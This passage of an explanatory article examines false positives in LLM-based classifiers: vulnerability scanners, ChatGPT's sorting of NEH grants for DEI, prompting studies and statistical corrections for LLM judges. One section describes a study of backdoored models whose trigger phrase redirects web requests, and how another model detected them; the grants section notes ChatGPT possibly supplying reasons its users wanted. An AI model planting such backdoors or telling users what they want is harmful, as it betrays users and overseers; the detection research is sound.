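
Repaired code can have other flaws, just as Selvam and Ghosh's negatives had other errors, so a flag on it may be correct. Such flaws can explain some of the false positives in these studies, but probably not most. For all 86 of MultiVer's flags on fixed samples to be correct, 84% of those samples would have to contain another flaw.

Reading the models' explanations is a more direct test. On the repaired FreeBSD function, the models most often argued that the new check didn't work. That claim is about the original flaw, and it is false even if the function has other flaws.

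Walker used a second model to identify which findings were reported in both the faulty and repaired versions. A finding in both could be a real flaw that the repair left alone, but one reported only in the repaired version is harder to defend, because the repair would have had to introduce the flaw. Depending on the prompt, Opus 4.6 reported such findings in 16% to 27% of pairs, and Walker considers it implausible that one security fix in four creates a new flaw. Walker also calculated a stricter pair score, which requires every finding in the faulty version to concern the known flaw and allows no findings in the repaired version. Opus 4.6 scored 9% to 16%. This is a minimum, because the model loses credit for any other real flaw it finds.

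Lu and colleagues scored the faulty and repaired versions of the code by different rules. They counted a flag on faulty code as correct only if the explanation identified the known flaw. They did not count a flag on repaired code as a false positive if the model correctly analysed the repair or raised a different concern. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) also compared explanations with the known cause and found that scoring only the yes-or-no verdicts greatly overestimates performance. Yes-or-no scoring unfairly penalises a model for finding a second flaw in repaired code, but this seems to lower scores less than lucky verdicts raise them.

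AISLE's test of its scanner was even more lenient. Fort describes a result on the repaired file as clean if it contains no finding related to the known flaw, so false alarms about the rest of the file did not count. That is a reasonable way to test whether the scanner recognises the repair, but it shows little about the work left for a maintainer, who has to read every finding. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 6,442 warnings from AI-based and traditional tools on 24 open-source projects and modules, and classified 5,896 (92%) as false positives.

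### Clean versions of a backdoored model

The most thorough set of matched controls comes from *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026). A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that only a secret phrase sets off. Bulut gave a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, further training to write code that makes web requests. In the main backdoored versions, the secret phrase made the code send its requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of the one the user requested.

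A script compared each version's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of the original model and produced a one-page list of the words that the change affected most. GPT-6 Astra then read the list and a short brief on what the training was meant to change, and judged whether the model did anything else that mattered for security. Bulut fixed the prompt, threshold and success criteria before building the test models.

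| What GPT-6 Astra reviewed | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 40 of 47 |
| Clean models | 7 of 320 |
| Clean models trained on answers with ".invalid" addresses | 2 of 320 |
| The same, with the phrase in every request for such an address | 3 of 320 |
| Backdoored models, revealing rows removed from the page | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored models, the same number of other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
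| Backdoored models, with a brief that allows the new address | 1 of 47 |
| Models with a harmless hidden rule | 0 of 16 |

The first two rows give a J of 0.83, and the results on 320 clean models put the false-positive rate below 4.1% with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra also described the backdoor correctly in all 40 of its correct flags. The other rows test different explanations for this success.

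GPT-6 Astra might have been flagging any model whose training data contained unusual addresses. Bulut therefore trained clean models on answers with just as many ".invalid" addresses, but only where users had asked for them. GPT-6 Astra flagged almost none of these models, but the control was weaker than planned because the original model could already write such addresses on request. The extra training taught it nothing new, and the word "invalid" appeared on only 2 of 736 pages. As Bulut acknowledges, this shows that the script rarely lists words merely because they were in the training data. It doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra could distinguish such a word from a backdoor if the script did list one.

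Removing rows from the page was a better test of GPT-6 Astra itself. Without the rows that revealed the backdoor, it flagged nothing. Blondlot's observers should likewise have seen nothing once Wood took away the prism. Removing the same number of other rows made almost no difference, so the page's shorter length did not explain the result. In a blank control of 20 reviews with no page, GPT-6 Astra put the probability of a security problem at exactly 50% every time, which was too low for a flag.

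Changing the brief is an unusually clean matched control, because the model and the page stay the same while what the client permits, and therefore the right answer, changes. GPT-6 Astra flagged one of the 47 backdoored models when the brief allowed the new address, but 42 when the brief allowed a different one. So it was comparing what each backdoored model did with what the client had requested, not simply reacting to a suspicious word.

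These controls support only a narrow claim. GPT-6 Astra missed all 12 models with a backdoor that changed a single character of the address, and all 48 whose backdoor came from a lighter form of training that adds small sets of weights. A simple script that read the same pages did nearly as well on the main backdoor. Both caught 40 of 47 models, but the script flagged 26 of the 320 clean models, compared with 7 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra caught 46 of 47 when it instead read a page based on running the models on six ordinary tasks. Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method and tries to evade it.

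## What controls reveal about classifiers made by prompting

GPT-6 Astra could tell a backdoor from a permitted change because Bulut's brief set out what the client allowed. Most people who turn a chatbot into a classifier write a single question and no brief. That question defines the category or leaves the model to define it. It also sets the threshold, since "Does this essay mention race?" covers more essays than "Is this essay mainly about race?" It limits the possible answers, so a yes-or-no question rules out "partly". It may also suggest that there is something to find, as "What is wrong with this code?" does.

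A false positive can come from any of these features of the question, or from a model that can't do the task however good the question is. As with blank controls, a tester can find the cause by changing one thing at a time. In March 2025, a US government employee used ChatGPT to sort more than a thousand grants without controls.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium or low for promoting DEI and related causes, or "N/A" if they saw no such risk.

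Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each "N/A" grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then giving an explanation. McMahon (2026), the judge who later heard the case, records in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

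*DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026), Fortune's account of the case, says that DOGE analysed 1,163 grants with ChatGPT and that 1,057 were flagged, which would be 91%. The court filings contradict this. *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (American Council of Learned Societies, 2026), filed by one of the groups that sued, puts the number of descriptions at 1,162, the last of which is in row 1,163 of the spreadsheet. The 1,057 grants combine those ChatGPT flagged with those NEH staff had already rated high, medium or low.

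Other figures in the case suggest that ChatGPT flagged roughly 60% to 65% of the 1,162 descriptions. About 400 grants had no flag from either the staff or ChatGPT. If they were all among the 1,162, ChatGPT answered "yes" for about 760. The cancellation lists suggest a slightly lower number. They held about 1,477 grants, and DOGE spared about 40. Depending on whether the 1,477 includes those 40, that leaves 420 to 460 unflagged grants and 700 to 740 "yes" answers.

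ChatGPT's answers affected the outcome less than the headlines suggest, because DOGE also cancelled most of the grants that ChatGPT didn't flag. Fox and Cavanaugh treated those grants as wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities. But American Council of Learned Societies also reports that the two refused to remove any DEI-related grant from the termination list. If they kept to that rule, the 40 or so grants that survived were all unflagged, and made up about a tenth of the unflagged group.

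The best-known "yes" was for a $349,000 grant to the High Point Museum in North Carolina to replace its ageing heating and air-conditioning system. ChatGPT explained that better preservation fitted "the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". The museum had already started the work, and its director told Rogelberg that it recovered about 70% of the award.

In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the mass termination violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry it out. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the judge permanently blocked the government from enforcing it. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. In a passage reproduced by SDNY Blog, McMahon rejected this argument because ChatGPT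 was "the Government's chosen instrument" and DOGE had written the prompt. On this reasoning, a classifier with no false positives would not have made the cancellations lawful. The case is now before the Second Circuit appeals court, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

### False positive or literal answer?

One of the grants was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black Louisianans in 1873. ChatGPT answered "yes" because the event had affected Black civil rights. That is a fair answer to whether the film relates "at all" to DEI. The staff's "N/A" can also be right, because they had considered whether the grant *promoted* DEI. Fox testified to a third definition, under which any grant about a specific minority group counted, so the film was a "yes".

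The correct answer for the museum's air conditioning is "no" under both the staff's definition and Fox's. It relates to DEI only through a chain of associations: cooler rooms preserve the collection, a preserved collection stays open to visitors, and visitors are diverse. If a chain that long counts, almost every grant relates to DEI, no known negative exists, and the question is useless for sorting grants.

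ChatGPT did not usually interpret the question that loosely. Rogelberg found 11 grants for such equipment in the spreadsheet, and ChatGPT flagged only two of them. The 95% interval for that rate is 2% to 52%. This is too wide to give a useful error rate, but it lies below the 60% or more that ChatGPT flagged overall, so its answers did depend on the descriptions. The two flagged descriptions may have contained something the other nine lacked. High Point's description mentioned keeping its collections accessible. But ChatGPT flagged the other one, from the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, for "environmental sustainability", which is a different subject from DEI.

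The clearest error, even allowing for the words "at all" in the prompt, is ChatGPT's answer about a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", restated the project's subject and added "#DEI", without naming any connection between the two.

The spreadsheet therefore mixes literal answers to a badly chosen question with false positives, and nobody can tell in what proportion without labelling a sample. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. This may have changed the answer to "yes" in some borderline cases, but ChatGPT also returned "no" for at least 400 grants despite the same repeated requests.

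### The controls Fox already had

Fox could have tested his question in advance on grants from the same agency. The staff had flagged roughly 300 to 350 grants, the number left after subtracting ChatGPT's estimated "yes" answers from the 1,057. Under the staff's definition, those were known positives and the "N/A" grants were known negatives, but Fox gave ChatGPT only the negatives. Even if ChatGPT had flagged every positive, a false-positive rate of 60% to 65% would have limited Youden's J to between 0.35 and 0.40.

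If Fox was checking the staff's work because he thought they had been too lenient, he needed his own ground truth. He could have read a hundred descriptions, written down his verdicts before seeing ChatGPT's, and counted the disagreements. This would also have forced him to decide what he meant by DEI.

A few variations would have separated the possible causes:

- To test the threshold, he could have replaced "relate at all to" with "have as its main purpose" and compared the number of flags.
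- To test for suggestion, he could have asked whether each project was *unrelated* to DEI. A description that got "yes" to both questions would have shown that the wording was deciding the answer.
- To test McMahon's explanation, he could have submitted the same descriptions in one long conversation and then each in a new one.
- For a matched control, he could have deleted the sentence about access from High Point's description and asked again.

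The required format was also a weakness because it put the verdict before the explanation. A language model writes its answer in order, so ChatGPT couldn't have used the explanation to reach the verdict, unless it reasoned in hidden text first. Its explanations may therefore be justifications for verdicts it had already given, and reading them is a poor substitute for running controls.

### Yes-or-no questions

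People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. Five models classified legal texts in response to differently worded questions. The neutral question offered two labels: "What kind of clause is this? Just answer 'Valid' or 'Void'." Another proposed the first label and asked for a yes or no: "Is this clause valid?" A third asked, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

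Braun expected more agreement with the yes-or-no wording and found less. Across 3,394 English questions, answers equivalent to the second label rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. The published counts point to a different conclusion. This table gives the share of English answers that rejected the first label, whichever word expressed the rejection:

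| Model | Neutral choice | "Is this…?" | "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 57% |

To reject the label in the last column, a model had to say "yes, I disagree", and all five did so more often than they had rejected it under the neutral wording. So the models were leaning against the proposed label, not towards the word "no". Braun missed this by comparing the "no" answers in the last column, which accept the first label, with neutral answers that reject it. The neutral wording is also an imperfect baseline because it always named the first label first, so a model that favours whatever comes first would look more accepting there than it is.

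The lean doesn't carry over to other languages. In German, the yes-or-no wording made Mistral reject the label more than three times as often, but made GPT-4o reject it 24% less often. Some models also lean towards "yes", such as the LLM judge in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. A tester therefore has to measure the direction of the lean for the model, language and question in use.

These results make the yes-or-no format an unlikely explanation for the many flags in the grants case, since the format made all five models more reluctant to answer yes in English. The undefined category and the words "at all" are more likely explanations, although Braun tested only legal texts.

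In AI-text detection, a model biased against whichever label the prompt proposes would tend to clear cheats if a teacher asked whether AI wrote an essay, and to accuse honest students if the teacher asked whether a person wrote it. *Detecting the Machine* asked one model whether AI wrote the text and several others whether a person did, so differences between their scores may partly reflect the wording. Asking each model both questions about the same controls would separate the effect of the wording from differences between the models.

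### Definitions and worked examples

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, measured how much defining a category in the prompt helps, using codebooks that economists had written for human annotators. In one task, the model decided whether a chat message in an economic game contained a promise. In the other two, it rated how many steps ahead a player was reasoning about the other players. The short prompts gave one line of instructions, and the long ones included the codebook's full definitions and background.

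GPT-5.4's accuracy on the two reasoning tasks rose from 47% and 50% with the short prompt to 81% on both with the long one, but its accuracy on promises rose only from 73.2% to 74.2%. Accuracy on promises for Qwen 3.5 397B, a large open model, fell from 70.5% to 66.2% with the full definitions.

Çelebi and Penczynski's explanation is that the model has to learn the technical idea of reasoning levels from the prompt, whereas it already has a concept of a promise. But that concept evidently differed from the annotators' in about a quarter of cases. Definitions didn't close the gap, and worked examples helped much more. Adding the codebook's 21 examples to the short prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on promises by 16.6 percentage points, to about 90%.

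"DEI", like "promise", appears far more often in a chatbot's training data than a term from game theory does. A definition alone might therefore have changed ChatGPT's verdicts less than critics of the prompt assume. A dozen labelled grants, including a few building repairs marked "No", might have changed them more. This is a guess based on one task, and the meaning of DEI is more disputed than that of a promise.

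Other common prompting advice, such as changing the layout or assigning the model a role like "behavioral economist", had no reliable effect on GPT-5.4. Having it reason at length raised accuracy on promises by 9.5 points with the short prompt, but lowered accuracy on one of the reasoning tasks by 11.5 points. Without the definitions, longer reasoning moved the model's answers further from the annotators' answers.

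The study scored only messages on which two human annotators agreed, and left out the disputed ones, where a tool is most likely to go wrong. Overall accuracy also counts misses and false alarms together, so a user who cares mainly about false accusations still needs a separate set of known negatives.

### Errors that survive a better prompt

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, examined the cases that a model gets wrong with a bare prompt. Nine models, all released by early 2025, labelled comments as toxic, hateful or offensive under the definitions of five datasets. The researchers then added the official definition, four examples or both, and also used software that chooses examples automatically. These changes corrected only 34.8% of the original errors. Errors that a model had made with high confidence were especially persistent.

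To judge that figure, we also need to know how many correct answers the new prompt spoils. With only two possible labels, a coin toss would correct half of the errors but also spoil half of the correct answers. Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments and gets 200 wrong. A new prompt that corrects 35% of the errors fixes 70 comments. If it also spoils 10% of the 800 correct answers, it adds 80 errors, and the total rises to 210. Someone who tests the new prompt only on the original errors will see the 70 corrections but miss the 80 new errors.

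The models did respond to definitions, including wrong ones. When Casanova and colleagues swapped in a definition from another dataset, a narrower one produced fewer "toxic" labels and a broader one produced more, but the models' stated confidence hardly changed. Users therefore need controls to detect a definition that is wrong for the job, because they can't rely on a drop in confidence.

One simple check is to ask the model to define the category. Casanova and colleagues asked each model questions such as "what makes content toxic?" and scored how closely the answer matched the dataset's definition. Models with closer matches tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. That accounts for only about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy, so the check can't replace a test on labelled cases. But it doesn't require any labelled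 cases, and Fox could have asked ChatGPT the same question about DEI. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a summary of their work, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez also advise trying several plausible definitions before labelling at scale, to see how much the results change.

### The same tweets, three models

Models given identical instructions can have very different false-positive rates. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label one set of tweets as hate speech or not, and a second set as offensive or not. The table gives the results with a plain prompt. J is Youden's J, calculated from the two rates beside it.

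| Model | Hate speech: sensitivity | False-positive rate | J | Offensive: sensitivity | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 68% | 24% | 0.45 | 27% | 3% | 0.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 69% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 53% | 0.40 | 74% | 18% | 0.56 |

Mistral wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless tweets in the first set, while Zephyr flagged only 24%. The ranking also depends on the category. Zephyr has the highest J for hate speech and by far the lowest for offensive language, even though the two categories are closely related. A tester who assumed that Zephyr's 3% false-positive rate on offensive language also applied to hate speech would have underestimated the hate speech rate by a factor of eight.

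Kotte also tried a prompt that stressed safety, one that told the model to act as a labelling function, and one that let it reason first. None fixed the problem across models. Only 43% of the hate-speech set was hateful, but Mistral labelled 75% of it hateful with the plain prompt and 65% with the best of the other three.

Zephyr's estimate of 43% was exactly right, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones, so a researcher who checked only the total would have found no error. These models are small and years behind current ones, so the rates are out of date. The ground truth also comes from human annotators, and people disagree about what is hateful.

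Differences of this kind can change what researchers conclude. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's, and compared each result with the one from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smaller ones for about half.

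Some of these reversals are less dramatic than they sound, because a conclusion counted as wrong if it crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a few labels could push a borderline result across it. Error rates approached 70% near that threshold. But researchers could also manipulate their results by choosing among models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a "significant" effect.

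Baumann and colleagues also report that the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. This is compatible with the ease of manipulation, because rewording a prompt can reverse a particular conclusion even if no style of prompt is safer on average. Researchers therefore can't avoid the problem by following guidelines for good prompts, and readers need to know how many prompts the researchers tried before they can judge a result.

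### "The controls failed, so general models can't do this"

When a prompted classifier fails a control, the result shows that one model, given one question, was wrong about one kind of input. Critics often conclude from an embarrassing failure that language models can't make that kind of judgment, but this conclusion also requires assuming that other models, questions and inputs would give similar results.

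The experiments above contradict each part of that assumption. On the same tweets with the same prompt, one model's false-positive rate was two and a half times another's. GPT-5.4 seemed unable to judge strategic reasoning when it scored 47% with a one-line prompt, but it scored 81% once it had the definitions. Zephyr's results changed completely between two sets of tweets. GPT-OSS-20b failed on the repaired FreeBSD function with AISLE's prompt but passed with clearbluejar's.

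The most familiar example is ChatGPT's performance as a detector of AI text. The Texas A&M–Commerce case discredited an instructor's use of ChatGPT in May 2023, but it doesn't show how a 2026 model would do with labelled samples of human and AI writing in its prompt. A chatbot has no record of what it has written for other people, which is a good reason to distrust its answer to "Did you write this?" People often argue from this that chatbots will always fail at detection, but the text itself can contain evidence that AI wrote it, and trained detectors find such evidence. Whether a prompt can get a general model to use that evidence is an open question, which a tester could answer with Epoch AI's passages of human and AI writing.

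To support the broad claim, a critic would need to test several current models on a representative sample of inputs that includes both known negatives and known positives. The prompts would need to be competent and include definitions and examples. If J stayed near zero throughout, the claim would be reasonable for the models available at that time.

A much narrower conclusion, about the model and question someone actually used, is often enough. The students in Texas did not need to prove that no chatbot could ever detect AI writing, and the High Point Museum did not need a theory of what language models can do.

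### "You prompted it wrong"

Defenders of a model can make the opposite mistake of blaming every failure on the prompt. In the grants case, the prompt was partly to blame, because the question was vague and invited a "yes". But the same question produced a "no" for nine of the 11 air-conditioning grants, so the wording did not force ChatGPT to flag the other two. It also did not force ChatGPT to find DEI in the history of plastics. Given the same poor instructions, a sensible human assistant would have rejected the plastics grant or asked what DEI was supposed to mean.

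As a general defence, the claim also cannot be refuted, because there is always another prompt to try. It becomes testable only when the defender names a better prompt and agrees in advance to accept the result. The evidence gives no reason to assume that such a prompt exists. In Casanova and colleagues' study, almost two-thirds of errors persisted through every attempt at improvement, and none of Kotte's prompts brought Mistral close to the true share of hate speech.

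The defender's test must include known positives. Adding "only say yes if you are certain" will probably reduce false positives, but it may reduce correct flags just as much, as happened when Rajan changed MultiVer's settings.

As with a detector's threshold, the defender has to choose the prompt on one set of controls and test it on another. Suppose a model has no ability and guesses, with a 50% chance of being right on each control. On ten known positives and ten known negatives, it has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of the 20 right. If the defender tries 20 prompts and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt does that well is 34%. That prompt would appear to work, but it would most likely get only about ten of the next 20 controls right.

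## Using control results to correct a model's verdicts

Some of a classifier's errors persist no matter how it is prompted. A tester who has measured these errors on controls can use arithmetic to remove much of their effect from the totals. The tester can also use the same controls to decide when the classifier should give no verdict.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It starts from the identity that a test's total positives equal its true positives plus its false positives.

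Suppose an LLM judge marks answers as correct or incorrect. "Correct" is the positive verdict here, so the known negatives are wrong answers, and a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge passes. If θ is the true share of correct answers and p is the share that the judge passes, then:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

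The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. If the judge passes 80% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the corrected share of correct answers is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/0.65, or about 77%. As a check, if 769 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge should pass about 731 of them and 69 of the 231 wrong ones, for a total of 800.

The result depends on the specificity, and the effect is much larger when the judge passes few answers. This table keeps the sensitivity at 0.95:

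| Specificity | True share if the judge passes 80% | True share if the judge passes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 0% |
| 70% | 77% | 15% |
| 80% | 80% | 27% |
| 90% | 82% | 35% |

A judge with a specificity of 60% would pass 40% of answers even if every one were wrong. When most answers are correct, sensitivity matters more. If a judge passes 80% of answers and has a specificity of 70%, assuming a sensitivity of 100% instead of 90% lowers the corrected share of right answers from 83% to 71%. At a specificity of 80%, the judge's misses and false alarms cancel out, as Zephyr's did on hate speech.

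The identity can also set a pass mark, as in *Noisy but Valid* (2026). Suppose a company wants to show that at most 5% of a model's answers break some rule, and its judge flags 90% of violations and 10% of acceptable answers. If exactly 5% of answers broke the rule, the judge would flag 0.10 + (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 14% of answers. The company therefore has to show that the judge's flag rate is below 14%, allowing for sampling error.

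The correction applies only to totals. It estimates that 69 of the 800 passed answers are wrong but doesn't show which ones, so it doesn't help a teacher judge a single flagged essay.

### How many labels, and which kind

The formula needs a sensitivity and a specificity, and a tester has only estimates of them from a calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which first appeared in November 2025, propose that anyone reporting an LLM judge's results should correct them and give an interval that includes this uncertainty. With n test answers, m₀ known negatives and m₁ known positives, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

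[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The first term is the uncertainty from the test answers, and the other two come from the calibration set. (The published interval also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples.)

If the judge in the example marked 1,000 answers, and the tester measured its error rates on 100 known negatives and 100 known positives, the 95% interval for the corrected rate would run from 70% to 85%. A tester who treated the error rates as exact would report 73% to 81%, which is too narrow. Having the judge mark a million more answers would only narrow the full interval to about 71% to 84%.

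Lee and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulations at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, with 200 labels in each simulation. Their intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's errors happened to cancel out.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of control. When the judge's error rates are low, the best ratio is approximately:

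m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity)]

In the example, this ratio is 0.25 × √6, or 0.61, so 200 labels should cover about 76 known negatives and 124 known positives. The judge is much worse on wrong answers, but few answers are wrong, so its performance on correct ones matters more. If it passed only 40% of answers, the ratio would be 3.7, and 157 of the 200 labels should go to known negatives. For a large test set, that split gives an interval about a fifth narrower than an equal one. The tester doesn't know the error rates in advance, so the procedure starts with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind.

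The tester could instead ignore the judge and use the same number of human labels to check 200 answers chosen at random. In the example, that would give an interval of about 71% to 83%, slightly narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to improve on human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

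For most of these judges, then, the correction saves labels only if the tester can use the same calibration set repeatedly.

### Using a calibration set again

The Rogan–Gladen estimate remains unbiased even if a new batch of answers contains more correct ones than the calibration set did, as long as the judge's error rates on correct and wrong answers stay the same. This is because sensitivity depends only on how the judge handles correct answers, and specificity only on how it handles wrong ones.

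The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, doesn't have this advantage. It takes the judge's pass rate on the test answers and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the pass rate in the calibration set. Suppose the tester in the example built a calibration set that was half correct answers and half wrong ones. The judge would pass 62.5% of it, 12.5 points more than it should. Subtracting that from 80% gives 67.5%, well below the true 77%.

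When the calibration set is a random sample of the test answers, though, prediction-powered inference is more efficient than Rogan–Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that its variance is always smaller in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. A refined version, PPI++, is more efficient still. It starts from the share of calibration answers that people judged correct and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the test and calibration sets. For a poor judge, the fraction shrinks towards zero, leaving the human result almost unchanged.

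When Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They then used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Chatbot Arena contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human votes for a tenth of the contests, or 41 to 49 votes. The judges' Youden's J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 points wide with the efficient methods. A standard 90% interval from the human votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so adding verdicts from judges this weak did not narrow the interval, even with the best method.

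Researchers have also applied the correction to data that differ in kind from the calibration set. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On the calibration set, it flagged 61 of 70 similar pairs and cleared 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. No calibration pair consisted of two human comments, so the corrected figures for such pairs assume that the judge's error rates carry over, which the study calls "a plausible but untested assumption". More labels of the same kind would not test that assumption. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about its own calibration data. That study had only 48 labelled cases for each condition, so its corrected comparison was also too imprecise to show which condition was better.

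### Corrected rates below zero

Correcting a judge's verdicts with too few labels can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four models recommended films, toys and local businesses that were not in the catalogue. An LLM judge decided whether each name matched a catalogue entry. Ravikumar labelled 201 recommendations by hand to measure the judge's errors, but only three of the labelled films were missing from the catalogue. When corrected for these errors, the estimated rate of films not in the catalogue was below zero for three of the four models.

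Ravikumar blames the negative rates on having only three labels. Three is certainly too few, because a judge that gets all three right could still have a specificity as low as 37%. But the published figures point to a different cause. They imply that the judge made one mistake on the 43 labelled films, rejecting one of the 40 that were in the catalogue. The formula therefore used 2.5% as the rate at which the judge rejects real films by mistake. For three of the models, the judge had rejected only 0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0% of all films, so subtracting the expected mistakes gave a negative result. If the judge had got that one film right, all four rates would have stayed positive.

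Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main results. The correction worked acceptably for toys, where about half of the recommendations were not in the catalogue. It changed the range of rates across the four models from 49–61% to 44–65%.

### Small J and two models

The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any error in the numerator. If the judge's pass rate is off by one percentage point, the corrected share is off by 1.5 points when J is 0.65 and by 10 points when J is 0.1. For a detector like MultiVer, whose J was indistinguishable from zero, no correction is possible.

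Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when a tester compares two models using one calibration set for both. If each corrected share uses the same sensitivity and specificity, subtracting one from the other leaves a simple result:

corrected gap = raw gap / J

A shared correction can widen the gap between two models but never reverse it. If the judge favours the wrong model, the correction makes the mistake worse.

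This happened on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two LLM judges put it well behind. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
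| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set per model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, one set per model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction evidently used the Qwen value, since −12.7 divided by 0.382 is about −33. Giving each model its own calibration set removed the confident error but left an interval more than 100 points wide. The PPI++ estimates were in the right direction but about three times too large.

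A tester could have anticipated this, because the judges' J clearly differed between the two models. On the mathematics questions, a tester would have had no such warning, because the two models were almost equally accurate and the data were consistent with the same J for both. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

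Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, and weakening the conclusion if J is low or differs between models. This requires labels for every model, so it brings back much of the labeling work that a shared calibration set would avoid.

### Letting the judge abstain

A calibration set can also be used to decide whether to accept a judge's verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had small open models judge answers to general-knowledge questions. They calculated an uncertainty score for each verdict from the probabilities the judge gave to "True" and "False". The score is highest when the two probabilities are equal. If it is above a threshold, the judge abstains and a person should decide.

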